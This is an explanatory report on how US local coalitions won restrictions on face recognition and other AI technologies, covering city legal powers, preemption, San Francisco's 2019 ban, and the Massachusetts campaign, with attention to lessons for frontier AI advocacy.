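# How local coalitions won restrictions on AI technologies, and which of their tactics carry over to frontier AI

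## What cities can restrict, and how a local campaign works

Since 2019, coalitions of residents, civil rights groups, tenants and others have persuaded cities and counties, mostly in the United States, to restrict particular AI technologies. San Francisco was first, banning its own agencies from using face recognition. Other places have also restricted police face recognition, as well as licence plate readers (cameras that record where and when each vehicle passed), software that recommends rents to landlords, and data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on. Police departments, vendors and industry groups fought many of these measures and stopped or reversed some.

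These are some of the clearest cases in which ordinary citizens have kept a government or a company from using an AI system at all. They therefore interest people who worry that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, might cause catastrophes. Whether those people can use the same tactics depends first on what a city can legally do.

### What a city or county controls

American cities have no sovereignty, and Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, a study of antismoking laws in 675 cities, call them "creatures of the state". States differ in how much power they give cities. Under Dillon's Rule, a city often cannot act on a subject unless the state has expressly permitted it. Under home rule, the state delegates certain local affairs to the city and interferes less, though courts keep reinterpreting which affairs count as local. Bauer, Funk and colleagues,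 in a survey of state technology law for the National League of Cities, list four Dillon's Rule states (Alabama, New Hampshire, Vermont and Virginia), 28 home rule states, and 18 where the position is mixed or unclear, including California and Texas.

Within those bounds a city or county has seven main instruments.

| Power | What it reaches | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Contracts for the city's own software, cameras and services | Tools that another agency owns and shares |
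| Budgeting | Money for a department or program | How staff use equipment they already have |
| Police oversight | Rules for the city's own officers: when they may search, who audits them | State police, federal agents and, usually, an elected county sheriff |
| Zoning | What may stand on a site, how large and how loud | What the owner computes inside |
| Local ordinances | Conduct within city limits, including that of private firms where state law leaves room | Subjects that state or federal law has closed to cities |
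| Ballot measures | The same ground as ordinances, by popular vote, where state law or the city charter allows it | Anything the city itself has no power to enact |
| Non-binding resolutions | Public attention, and officials elsewhere | Anyone's legal duties |

A council has the most power over AI use in its own departments, because it can decline a purchase without proving harm. Bauer and colleagues describe how Fort Worth, Texas, put $250,000 into its 2024 budget for a year-long trial in which AI analyses footage from vehicles driving around the city to find dead streetlights, among other things. The council could have prevented the trial by leaving that line out of the budget, without passing a law about AI.

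A common gap in city restrictions is that police can still use other agencies' systems. The sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, launched a face recognition system in 2001 that police across the state can query. It received up to 8,000 searches a month, according to the ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous* (2019), and officers in Jacksonville, on the other side of Florida, used it to identify a drug suspect. A city's officers could therefore use the sheriff's system even if their council had refused to buy one. Restrictions can also leave out private owners. San Francisco's ban still let landlords control their front doors with face recognition, according to the Policing Project's *The growing world of face recognition legislation*, a 2019 review from New York University's law school. Zoning does bind private owners directly, which is why so much of the fight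 over data centers is about planning decisions.

### Five kinds of measure

Local restrictions differ in how easily an opponent can undo them, though news reports tend to call them all bans. A ban is a legal prohibition with no end date, such as San Francisco's. A moratorium is a legal pause for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. In 2020 Vermont stopped its police from using face recognition and charged a state council with recommending a policy to replace the pause. A surveillance oversight ordinance requires public notice, a use policy and a council vote before an agency may acquire surveillance technology. San Francisco passed one in the same package as its ban. In a contract cancellation, a city ends, rejects or declines to renew a purchase without necessarily forbidding the technology, as when Orlando, Florida, ended its arrangement with Amazon in 2019 after testing the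 company's face recognition software. A resolution records the council's opinion, even on subjects over which the city has no authority. In 2018 Los Angeles passed one supporting the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons.

People who agree that a technology needs regulating can still disagree over whether to ban it or impose a moratorium. Frank Noto, president of the community group Stop Crime SF, told the ABA Journal that his group wanted regulation and would have accepted a moratorium, but that a permanent ban was "stupid" because it ruled out uses such as finding a kidnap victim or a lost person with dementia. A ban is less permanent than he implied, since the city can repeal it. But repeal requires opponents of the ban to win a majority, whereas a fixed-term moratorium ends unless its supporters win another vote.

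An oversight ordinance requires an agency to make the case for a technology it wants to buy, but it also gives the council regular opportunities to approve purchases. Campaigners who win an ordinance secure a review process, and the outcome of each review depends on who sits on the council at the time.

### Preemption

A state can override local law on a subject, and Congress can override both state and local law, which is called preemption. Preemption can be partial. West Virginia forbids its cities to regulate sidewalk delivery robots at all, while Louisiana lets its cities ban the robots outright. Bauer and colleagues found that, as of September 2023, 51% of states had placed limits on local authority in at least one of the three fields they surveyed: AI, delivery robots and face recognition.

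The best data on the effects of preemption come from tobacco. Shipan and Volden followed every US city of 50,000 people or more from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each one restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes. A state law on the same subject without preemption lowered the odds that a city would pass its own by 26%, while one that preempted local action lowered them by 94%. The tobacco industry pursued preemptive state laws because a single one could override restrictions in dozens of towns.

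North Carolina shows how much local action a preemption law can suppress. Its legislature gave localities three months to pass their own smoking rules before preemption took effect, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. Shipan and Volden also found somewhat more local adoption in states with more tobacco lobbyists in the capital. They cautiously interpret this as a sign that campaigners who expected to lose at the state level turned to the cities. If so, local campaigns may do best in the same states where an industry is most able to get them overridden.

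### How face recognition works

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes three steps in face recognition. The software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a mathematical template, then compares that template with one or more stored ones and returns a similarity score. In one-to-one verification, the software checks a face against a single known image, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In one-to-many search, it compares a face with a whole database to find out who the person is.

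Campaigners object mainly to one-to-many search, in which software identifies or tracks people by comparing their faces with a database. They usually call government use of it face surveillance. A law that defines face recognition too loosely can also cover officials' phones.

Police can run a one-to-many search after a crime by submitting a still from a security camera and receiving a list of similar faces. They can also scan people live as they walk past a camera and compare each face with a watchlist. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, describes a third use, in which an officer photographs someone in the street and searches with a phone app. Every police force in England and Wales searches after the fact, and at least 13 have used live scanning. The difference matters a great deal politically because live cameras scan everyone who passes, not just suspects.

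Someone must also decide how high a score must be to count as a match. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system at the setting that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. It found an 89% chance that the system would spot a person on the watchlist and, with 10,000 faces on the list, at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance that it would wrongly flag a passer-by. If 60,000 people walk past in a day, that worst-case rate would produce about ten false alerts.

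In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, his January 2020 testimony to Congress, Charles Romine of the US standards agency NIST reported that in one-to-many searches, most algorithms produced more false matches for women and for African Americans, and the most for African American women. Some of the most accurate algorithms had similar rates across those groups. He warned against thinking of the technology as either always accurate or always error prone.

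American cities also set their own rules. *Facial Recognition Report* (Geraghty, 2021) found that New York searched only mug shots while Lincoln, Nebraska, also searched driver's licence photographs, and that Albuquerque required probable cause before a search while Lincoln required no particular level of suspicion.

### Framing, coalitions and the spread of policy

Every campaign has to choose how to describe the problem, and Romine's finding about accuracy bears on that choice. Political scientists call this framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Most people still use this definition. Framing can change which policies people support. In one survey Entman cites, a majority supported the rights of people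 with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

Face recognition invites a similar split, and its critics also make two different arguments. One is that the software misidentifies Black women, a problem vendors can offer to fix with better software. Peter Trepp, head of the face recognition company FaceFirst, made that reply in 2019, telling the ABA Journal that critics relied on outdated studies. The other argument is that the state can follow anyone anywhere, which better software makes worse. San Francisco's sponsors used both arguments. The accuracy argument is easier to document and has victims, but it weakens as the algorithms improve.

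The second idea is the advocacy coalition, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s. Sabatier's 1988 definition, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions*, covers people in many positions, from elected officials to researchers, who share a set of beliefs about a policy and coordinate over time. A newspaper might use "coalition" for two groups that testify on the same side one evening and agree on nothing else, but they wouldn't meet Sabatier's definition. Opponents of restrictions can also form an advocacy coalition, such as a police union, a camera vendor and a sympathetic council member, just as a civil liberties group and its allies can.

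*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) lists the resources coalitions use: formal authority to decide, public opinion, information, people they can mobilize, money and skilled leadership. Local campaigners are usually short of money, and they work hard to find a sponsor on the council because council members have formal authority. The paper also sets out a hypothesis that a coalition will give up secondary positions before it concedes a core belief, although tests of the framework's hypotheses about coalitions have had mixed results. If this one holds, one would expect a group that thinks face surveillance is intolerable to accept an oversight ordinance as a step and later push for more.

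Policy diffusion, the third idea, is the spread of a policy from one government to others that know of it. Shipan and Volden distinguished four mechanisms and used the smoking data to separate them:

- Learning: officials see that a policy has worked elsewhere. When the share of a state's population living under a local smoking rule rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city would adopt the rule rose by 49%.
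- Competition: officials fear losing business to the next town. A city with three neighbours of its own size, none with the rule, had 14% lower odds of adopting than a city with no near neighbours.
- Imitation: officials copy a leading city in order to resemble it. A city was about three times as likely to act once its nearest larger neighbour had. With the other mechanisms in the same model, the effect shrank to odds about 1.6 times as high, and it faded within a couple of years.
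- Coercion: a higher government uses its power over a lower one, as in preemption.

Shipan and Volden measured officials' opportunity to learn, not learning itself, so part of that effect may come from something else, such as one advocacy group working its way through a state. The proportions also won't carry over exactly to AI. A restaurant smoking rule might send diners to the next town, but a ban on police face recognition gives nobody a reason to go elsewhere, so fear of competition should matter little there. It should matter a good deal for data centers, because a neighbouring county may want the tax revenue.

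### When a campaign has succeeded

Three questions settle whether a campaign succeeded: did the government adopt the measure, did the measure survive, and did practice change?

Adoption is easy to check, but it can mislead because a city may later repeal the measure. Shipan and Volden could treat the passage of a smoking law as final because cities rarely repealed them. Restrictions on surveillance can't be presumed to last, because the police department that wanted the tool is still there the next year and can cite new crimes to argue for it. Gilardi (2016) notes that researchers can study the abandonment of policies in the same way as their adoption. Weible and Nohrstedt advise following a policy for ten years or more, and even San Francisco's ban is only seven years old.

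Practice is the hardest to observe, since police searches leave few public traces. It can also change for reasons unrelated to a campaign. Orlando's trial of Amazon's face recognition software never got under way because the city's bandwidth was too slow and its cameras were incompatible with the software. Yet the trial would look like a victory on any list of cities that gave up face recognition.

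A list of victories has a worse defect, which is that it leaves out the losses. If a broad coalition packed the hearing in each of ten cities that passed a ban, the coalitions would look decisive, even if equally broad coalitions had packed hearings and lost in twenty other cities. Shipan and Volden avoided this problem by including every city above their population cutoff, whether or not it ever passed a smoking law, and counting each year in which it could have acted and did not. Only a comparison of that kind could have revealed the effect of preemption, since a list of victories omits towns that never passed a law because their state forbade it.

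## San Francisco, 2019: the first ban on city use of face recognition

San Francisco's ban followed about six years of campaigning around the Bay Area, most of it not about face recognition. In 2013 people in Oakland discovered that their city planned to link video cameras, gunshot detectors and plate readers in a network called the Domain Awareness Center. Schuppe, in *San Francisco's ban is just the beginning of a national battle*, a 2019 report for NBC News, writes that Oakland scrapped the plan after a public backlash. Cagle and Rosenberg (2020), in *Fighting Local Surveillance*, say only that campaigners stopped the center from expanding. A citizens' committee then recommended a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission. The city council appoints the commission's members, who advise on purchases of surveillance technology, and its meetings gave campaigners a regular public forum for questioning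 those purchases. In 2018, with the commission's backing, Oakland passed a surveillance oversight ordinance.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was by then campaigning for such ordinances nationally. Its campaign, Community Control Over Police Surveillance, began in 2016 and offered cities a model bill first developed by the ACLU of California. By May 2019 Schuppe counted eleven local governments that had passed an oversight law, many of them using the ACLU's wording. Six other municipalities in Northern California had recently tightened their rules on surveillance (Mehrotra 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). San Francisco's supervisors, the eleven members of its legislature, were therefore considering a kind of law that their neighbours already had, except for the ban on face recognition.

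A plate reader in San Francisco had also wrongly flagged Denise Green's Lexus as stolen, on 30 March 2009 according to the ACLU's *San Francisco Woman Pulled Out of Car at Gunpoint*. *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court decision, recounts that a sergeant stopped Green, a 47-year-old Black woman, without checking the plate by eye. Officers held her at gunpoint, handcuffed her, forced her to her knees and detained her for up to twenty minutes before they ran the plate and found the mistake. The city paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits. Mehrotra treats the arrest, which he misdates to 2014, as the start of the rethinking that led to the ban. A ten-year-old incident is unlikely to explain the 2019 vote by itself, but it showed what can happen when police trust a machine's match. The ordinance banned city use of face recognition but let police keep their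 plate readers, subject to an approved policy.

The ACLU of Northern California and its allies began the San Francisco campaign in autumn 2018. That November, voters approved Proposition B, a "Privacy First Policy" sponsored by Supervisor Aaron Peskin. In January 2019 Peskin introduced the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance. His fact sheet, *"Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance" & Facial Recognition Ban*, presented the ordinance as the way to carry out Proposition B, so opponents had to argue against the details of a policy voters had just endorsed in general terms.

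### Who was in the coalition

Twenty-five groups backed the bill in an April letter to city officials. *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, the ACLU of Northern California's statement on the day of the vote, listed 27 groups. The ACLU led the coalition. Its lawyer Matt Cagle helped draft the ordinance, and its organizers had spent years getting to know racial justice groups, congregations, homeless advocates and the Public Defender's Office.

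Other members added what the ACLU lacked. Oakland Privacy, Media Alliance and Secure Justice supplied people who had already won campaigns across the Bay. The Public Defender's Racial Justice Committee spoke from inside city government for the people police arrest. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, Centro Legal de la Raza, the Coalition on Homelessness and the Transgender Law Center represented residents with particular reasons to fear police databases or federal immigration agents. Two Democratic clubs, one named for Harvey Milk and one Latino, connected the campaign to local party activists, whose help supervisors need at election time. The Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to restrict federal power, was one of the few members from outside the left. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, contributed lawyers and technologists, and did some of its most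 useful work after the law passed.

The length of the list overstates how many independent groups did the work. Tracy Rosenberg ran Media Alliance and helped coordinate Oakland Privacy. Brian Hofer spoke for Secure Justice and chaired Oakland's privacy commission. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Rules Committee Meeting Minutes* (2019) for three hearings identify speakers from only seven of the 27 groups, although others may have spoken without giving an affiliation. By Sabatier's definition, which requires coordination over time, the Bay Area core was clearly an advocacy coalition, but some of the national groups may have contributed little more than their names. The list included no trade unions, business associations or neighbourhood groups.

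### The method the campaigners wrote down

In April 2020 Cagle and Rosenberg published their method as a toolkit, with sample documents, so that people elsewhere could repeat it. Its main steps are:

1. Find out what the city has or wants. Campaigners read council agendas, follow federal homeland security grants, ask officials and file public records requests, each limited to one technology. In 2014 an ACLU intern found a police drone buried in hundreds of pages of San Jose council papers. The council had not known about it.
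2. Recruit partners one conversation at a time, starting with what they already work on, and settle early which positions no member will give up.
3. Choose a goal. For newcomers, the toolkit suggests opposing a single purchase, which needs no legislation. More experienced groups can seek an oversight ordinance, a ban, a privacy commission or an inventory of what the city owns.
4. Find an author, meaning a council member who will introduce the bill. Four or five people should go to the meeting, preferably voters from the member's district, with one clear request and a model bill to leave behind.
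5. Send a coalition letter at least a week before the relevant meeting.
6. Take the committee stage seriously, because members often settle the substance of a bill there.
7. Bring as many partners as possible to speak in public comment, with a template that each can adapt. Speakers usually get between one and three minutes, and a hundred written words take about a minute to say.
8. After a win, keep filing records requests to check that officials comply.

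Cagle and Rosenberg wrote the toolkit after the campaign had won, so it is good evidence of what the campaigners did and weaker evidence of which steps mattered. According to the hearing record, supporters outnumbered opponents by 13 speakers to one on 15 April. On 6 May, when the Rules Committee voted, opponents outnumbered supporters by 12 to nine, but the committee still approved the bill 3–0. Two of the three committee members were already co-sponsors, and five of the eleven supervisors had sponsored the bill, one short of a majority. Peskin and his allies seem to have done most of the persuading before the 6 May hearing. Public comment may still have helped earlier, or made it easier for sponsors to keep supporting the bill.

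The messaging framework in the ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* uses lines from the San Francisco campaign. It starts with a theme of two or three sentences, followed by values, the problem, the solution, replies to opponents and a call to action. Its central argument is that secret surveillance makes people "less safe and less free", which disputes the police's claim to speak for public safety rather than arguing for privacy alone. It also includes an appeal to city leaders to "redefine what tech leadership means", which suits a city proud of its technology industry.

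Almost nothing in the sample lines depends on the software making mistakes. The toolkit's sample coalition letter lists the power to track people first and misidentification second, citing tests that found biased errors. It calls the technology ripe for abuse "regardless of its accuracy". Vendors therefore could not answer the campaign's main objection by promising better software. Hofer told Mehrotra that his biggest worry was that face recognition would "get too good". Peskin's fact sheet, by contrast, gave inaccuracy for women and people of color as a main reason for the ban.

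The letter's third argument is based on a poll in which 79% of Bay Area respondents opposed letting the government monitor and track people with biometric information. Someone who opposes tracking might still accept using face recognition to identify a robbery suspect caught on camera, so the poll does not show that 79% wanted the ban.

### One sentence in a 22-page law

Most of the 22-page final text, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), sets up an oversight process. A department that wants a surveillance tool must describe the tool's costs, uses and effects on civil rights. The city's Committee on Information Technology then drafts a use policy and considers it at a public hearing, and the Board votes on it. Departments must report on each tool every year, and the city's controller audits them.

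The ban is one sentence on page 11, which makes it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or information obtained from it. Neither the ordinance's title nor its long official summary mentions faces. Nobody was hiding the ban, which was in the heading of Peskin's fact sheet and in most headlines, but placing it inside a longer ordinance did affect the debate.

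On 14 May Peskin told his colleagues that, with the "narrow exception" of face recognition, the ordinance was "not designed to stop the use of any technologies that we currently employ", according to Piedmont Exedra's *SF Supes vote to ban facial recognition technology*. sf.citi's *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo from a technology trade group to its members, summarizes the questions that followed, none of which concerned the ban. Supervisor Catherine Stefani asked whether police would have to take officers off the street to write policies, and a police official estimated that the work would occupy two to four employees for about a year. A transit official warned that riders and drivers would be at risk if the Board rejected the agency's policies. Another supervisor asked about sharing data with federal agencies.

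The Board passed the bill 8–1, with Stefani opposed and two co-sponsors absent. It gave final approval 10–1 on 21 May and passed a slightly corrected duplicate by the same margin on 4 June. Mayor London Breed let the duplicate become law without her signature.

Including the ban in an oversight law probably helped it pass. Supervisors who cared mainly about accountability could accept the ban as part of the law, and departments focused their objections on paperwork and deadlines. But with a margin of nine votes, a separate ban might well have passed too, and other cities have since adopted standalone bans.

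### What opponents argued and what they won

Police and vendors mostly argued that the city should regulate the technology instead of prohibiting it. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said cities could put safeguards on police use. He also dismissed comparisons with Chinese state surveillance, saying San Francisco was "more at risk of becoming Cuba than China", according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. Matthew Feeney of the libertarian Cato Institute proposed letting police use the technology only if they did not scan people live, their database held only people wanted for violent crimes, and the software reached 95% confidence across all demographic groups.

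Feeney's proposal exposes a gap in the campaign's case. The campaign's strongest argument was about following people around the city, and searching a small database for a murder suspect doesn't do that. Supporters had a partial answer. They argued that police databases already over-represent communities that police have targeted, and that existing cameras could feed a wider network once the software was in place. But they did not show that narrow rules would fail. The ordinance has an emergency clause that allows temporary use of surveillance tools when someone is in imminent danger, but the clause probably doesn't cover face recognition because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter. That would rule out face recognition even in the kidnapping cases that worried Frank Noto of Stop Crime SF.

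Noto's position seems to have changed. The minutes list him as an opponent on 22 April and a supporter on 6 May, after the committee had amended the bill, though another speaker from Stop Crime still opposed it. Since he had objected to a permanent ban, he may have been supporting the oversight half of the bill.

Local industry hardly fought the ban. Mehrotra describes local opposition as minimal, and the trade group only sent its members an informational memo. NEC, a large supplier of face recognition to police, was sending representatives to talk to members of Congress. Jim Burch, president of the National Police Foundation, admitted to Schuppe that police secrecy about the technology had "probably come back to haunt us", because stories of misuse had spread instead.

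Opponents had more success with the details of the law. Biometric Update reported that the Board made some amendments that police suggested. Comparing the enacted law with the Board's first text of *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* shows which parts changed.

| Provision | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to propose policies for existing tools | 120 days, with one extension of up to 90 days | 180 days, with repeated extensions of up to 90 days |
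| Existing tools with no approved policy | Use must stop if the Board has not approved a policy within 180 days | Use may continue until the Board acts |
| Regular supply of data from outsiders' surveillance tools | Not listed separately | Needs a policy approved by the Board |
| Face recognition | Unlawful for every department | Unlawful, except in federally regulated parts of the airport and port; receiving unrequested results is allowed if the department logs them |

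The Board also struck a clause that would have made knowing misuse a misdemeanor, which left lawsuits against the city as the main means of enforcement. The change to the third row helped campaigners because it closed one way for a department to rely on someone else's cameras. Overall, opponents weakened the oversight process a good deal but barely changed the ban.

### Who could still use face recognition

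The ordinance applied only to city departments, so private parties and federal agencies could keep using face recognition. Police could still accept footage from private cameras, but they could not request the results of a face search.

The ordinance's definition of a "department" also excludes two elected officials, the district attorney and the sheriff, when they are investigating or prosecuting, provided they certify in writing that they need a particular tool and that the law would obstruct their work. Because the ban covers only departments, such a certificate would appear to exempt them from the ban as well. The Board can call a hearing on a certificate, but the ordinance gives it no power to reject one.

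### The law since 2019

Peskin expected to amend the ordinance, and he did so within seven months. Its definition of face recognition included verification, so the ban, read literally, made it unlawful for a department to own a phone with face unlock. In December the Board unanimously passed *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), which lets departments buy and keep devices with built-in face recognition if the manufacturer included the feature, the department needs the device for another purpose, and nobody uses the feature.

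The same amendment made the law harder to enforce. People can now sue only if a violation affects them and the city has failed to correct it within 30 days of receiving notice. This process can work for a camera, which a department can switch off, but it is less useful against a single face search, which is over before anyone outside the department hears of it.

The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run face searches for them at least five times since the ban, without getting a match. The ordinance forbids such requests because it covers information obtained from face recognition as well as the software itself.

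The law's oversight rules have fared worse than the ban. The ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* gives the campaigners' account of the first few years. During the summer 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, San Francisco police watched demonstrators live through hundreds of private cameras without the Board's approval. EFF found out two months later through a records request, and EFF and the ACLU sued on behalf of three activists. The ACLU credits the ban with preventing police from using face recognition to identify the marchers.

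In January 2022 Breed proposed a ballot measure to give police broad exceptions to the law. Nearly three dozen groups signed a letter against it, residents sent the supervisors many messages, and she withdrew it two months later. That summer the police asked for live access to private cameras whenever they suspected even a minor crime. Campaigners sent the supervisors more than 800 letters and commissioned a poll in which 60% of residents opposed the plan. The Board approved it 7–4, but because of the process campaigners had won in 2019, it replaced the proposed permanent program with a 15-month trial and required an independent audit.

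Breed returned to the ballot and won in March 2024, when voters approved Proposition E. It let police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they brought a policy to the Board. The city's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance* also exempts from the 2019 law any cameras that the police chief approves. Campaigners had relied on being able to contest each new tool in public before police bought it. Proposition E removed that opportunity for much of what police might want, through the same kind of popular vote that Peskin had used to justify the 2019 law.

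The concession on existing tools also weakened the law. When the San Francisco Board of Supervisors revised it again in 2024, one issue was existing technology that still had no approved policy. Peskin's first draft would have required departments to stop using those tools years earlier.

By 2026 the dispute had moved to plate readers. A Human Rights Commission investigation found gaps in the city's oversight of its cameras from the company Flock. In September Mayor Daniel Lurie kept the cameras and tightened the rules, but did not adopt all of the commission's recommendations (Maxwell 2026, *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation*). EFF called the safeguards weak. Sturm (2026) noted in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's 'Performative'* that similar existing rules had failed to prevent questionable searches. In July the Board had also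 been due to consider a much larger bill that contained a further cut in surveillance oversight (Bultman 2026, *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*).

The ban has outlasted all of this, and the San Francisco Police Department's website still describes it as the law. But police can also cite the Board's approval to defend their practices. San Francisco keeps its license plate photos longer than other Bay Area cities do. When Solinsky Duryea (2026) asked why in *Mayor's 'strong' policies leave police with Flock photos longer*, the department said it was bound by an ordinance the supervisors had approved in 2023.

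## Massachusetts and after: how face surveillance bans spread

Within weeks of San Francisco's vote, the ACLU of Massachusetts launched a campaign called Press Pause on Face Surveillance. It opened in June 2019 with a telephone poll of 503 registered voters, reported in *Massachusetts voters strongly support pausing use of unregulated face recognition technology*. About 79% supported a moratorium on government use, including half of the Republicans, and 91% thought the state should regulate the technology. The 91% figure helped the campaign less than it seems to, because people who wanted permissive rules could also agree that the state should regulate.

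### Bans in cities, a pause from the state

The campaign asked city councils to ban their own agencies from using face recognition, and it asked the legislature for a moratorium covering every public agency in Massachusetts. EFF told its supporters that the moratorium would last until lawmakers passed a statute that named the agencies allowed to use the technology, required audits, protected civil liberties and set minimum accuracy rates.

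Kade Crockford, who ran the branch's technology program, gave the reason in Vice's *A Second U.S. City Has Banned Facial Recognition*: "State governments have the capacity to regulate, whereas local governments really don't." A state can create an institution to oversee how police use a tool, but in Crockford's view a city can't and should therefore refuse the tool altogether.

That argument is only partly right. Oakland already had a privacy commission. Somerville, the first Massachusetts city to pass a ban, later adopted an oversight ordinance, under which it approved a school's request for a gunshot detection system, according to Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?*. So cities can review surveillance tools, though a small one may lack the staff to check how officers use them afterwards. The plan also let campaigners win a ban from a friendly council within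 months and then use it to lobby legislators. Somerville's council endorsed the state moratorium bills and considered its own ordinance, as EFF noted at the time.

Somerville's ban began as a petition by Ben Ewen-Campen, a city council member who worked with the ACLU, according to MassLive's *'It's untested, biased'* (2019). He told Governing that the ban was pre-emptive: he had seen the technology spreading to other municipalities with little public process, and he wanted to block it quickly instead of waiting for his colleagues to write more detailed rules. The council still spent several hours on enforcement. Biometric Update's *Somerville second U.S. city to ban public biometric facial recognition* reported that members barred the city from using face recognition data in municipal proceedings and let residents sue for $100 per violation or $1,000, whichever was higher. The council passed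 the ban unanimously in late June 2019.

Brookline and Northampton followed in December 2019, Cambridge in January 2020, Springfield in February, Boston in June and Easthampton in July. Worcester passed the eighth measure in December 2021, by the count in the ACLU of Massachusetts' *5 Years of Delivering Results*. That count includes Springfield, although the ACLU's announcement of the Springfield vote called the measure a moratorium. Boston mattered most because its size let the campaign claim to have protected more than a million people in total.

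### Making the evidence

In 2019 Crockford called face surveillance "dangerous when it doesn't work, and when it does". Most of the campaign's evidence concerned the dangers of the technology when it fails.

The most quoted figures came from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries through commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. The software guessed whether each face was male or female, and was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. It didn't search a database for a match, so the study didn't measure how often police software names the wrong person. Campaigners tended to blur this difference. *Why Ban Facial Recognition?*, a briefing from Safety Not Surveillance, the coalition that won a ban in Minneapolis,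 puts the two figures just below a line about false arrests.

*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow 2018) describes the first of the ACLU's own tests of face matching. The ACLU of Northern California loaded 25,000 arrest photos into Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, and searched them for every member of the House and Senate at the default settings. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and the whole test cost $12.33. Nearly 40% of the 28 were people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. With only 28 matches the gap could be luck, but chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in fifty.

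In October 2019 the ACLU of Massachusetts repeated the test, comparing 188 professional athletes from the Boston area with 20,000 arrest photos. The software falsely matched 27 athletes, including Duron Harmon of the New England Patriots, who spoke for the campaign in the announcement, *Facial recognition technology falsely identifies famous athletes*. The announcement called this nearly one in six, though 27 of 188 is closer to one in seven. It reported no difference by race, so the test was evidence of error but not of bias.

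Amazon replied that the ACLU was using the software incorrectly, Business Insider reported. The objection has some force, because a stricter threshold would have removed some of the false matches. But a police department could also leave the default setting in place, and no Massachusetts law then required a stricter one. The tests worked so well as publicity because an error rate that was tiny per comparison still linked one legislator in 19 to a stranger's arrest. Searching for 535 members of Congress among 25,000 photos takes more than 13 million comparisons, so 28 wrong matches is roughly one in every 480,000. The legislators wrongly matched included Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who later sponsored a federal moratorium bill.

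Much stronger evidence came in December 2019, when NIST, the federal standards agency, published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST had tested face matching itself, on millions of photographs, and wasn't campaigning for anything. But most of the first seven cities had voted by then.

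Accuracy has improved since, at least on good photographs. A 2023 law review article cited by Governing gives one algorithm's error rate as 0.18% when it compared mugshots with 12 million other mugshots. The same algorithm's error rate was 7.1% on images like those from shop cameras or cash machines, even against a smaller database. Police often have only such images. A better algorithm also doesn't correct officers' decisions about which photo to submit and which candidate to pursue.

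A restriction that depends on the bias argument can be replaced by an accuracy standard, as happened in Virginia. In 2021 its legislature barred local police from using face recognition. Ryan McDougle, the state senator who had strengthened the bill, worried about inaccurate matches and wanted time for the state to write fuller rules. A year later the legislature replaced the ban with a law allowing police to use software that NIST rated at least 98% accurate across races and genders. The Massachusetts moratorium bill also made minimum accuracy rates one of its conditions for ending the pause, while the city bans had no such condition.

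The branch also collected evidence that stays useful as the software improves. Its staff filed 400 requests for records from 2018 to 2020 and obtained 1,400 documents, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition had an unruly couple of years in Massachusetts*. In one set of emails, the head of a face recognition company admitted to officials in Plymouth that his product might work only 30% of the time, while pressing them to install it in schools and public streets. The secrecy around the purchasing would have embarrassed the town even if the software had worked perfectly.

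### What the state did

The state half of the plan went less well. By July 2020 the Massachusetts Senate had endorsed a moratorium, according to GBH's *Carol Rose on the push to ban facial recognition technology statewide* (2020). The proposal then became part of a large police reform bill that followed the killing of George Floyd. In December the legislature sent Governor Charlie Baker a version that would have barred nearly all public agencies from using face recognition. Baker sent it back, arguing that the technology helped police solve serious crimes, and lawmakers accepted weaker limits. The law he signed on 31 December generally requires police to get a court order and have the state police, the FBI or the state's motor vehicle registry run the search. Cities could still go further, as Worcester did a year later.

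The law also created the Special Commission to Evaluate Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology, whose *Final Report* (2022) describes its work. Five of the 21 people who served on it came from the police, the district attorneys or the state's public safety office. Crockford also served, as did William Brooks, the Norwood police chief, who compared face recognition to an anonymous tip line, where a tip gives detectives a name to check but is never used in court and does not by itself send anyone to prison.

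The comparison is incomplete because a tipster usually has some reason to suspect the person, whereas the software picks people only because they look like the suspect. Brooks mentioned that one way to confirm a tip is to have an eyewitness pick the man from a set of photos, but an eyewitness may well pick an innocent man whom the software selected for resembling the suspect.

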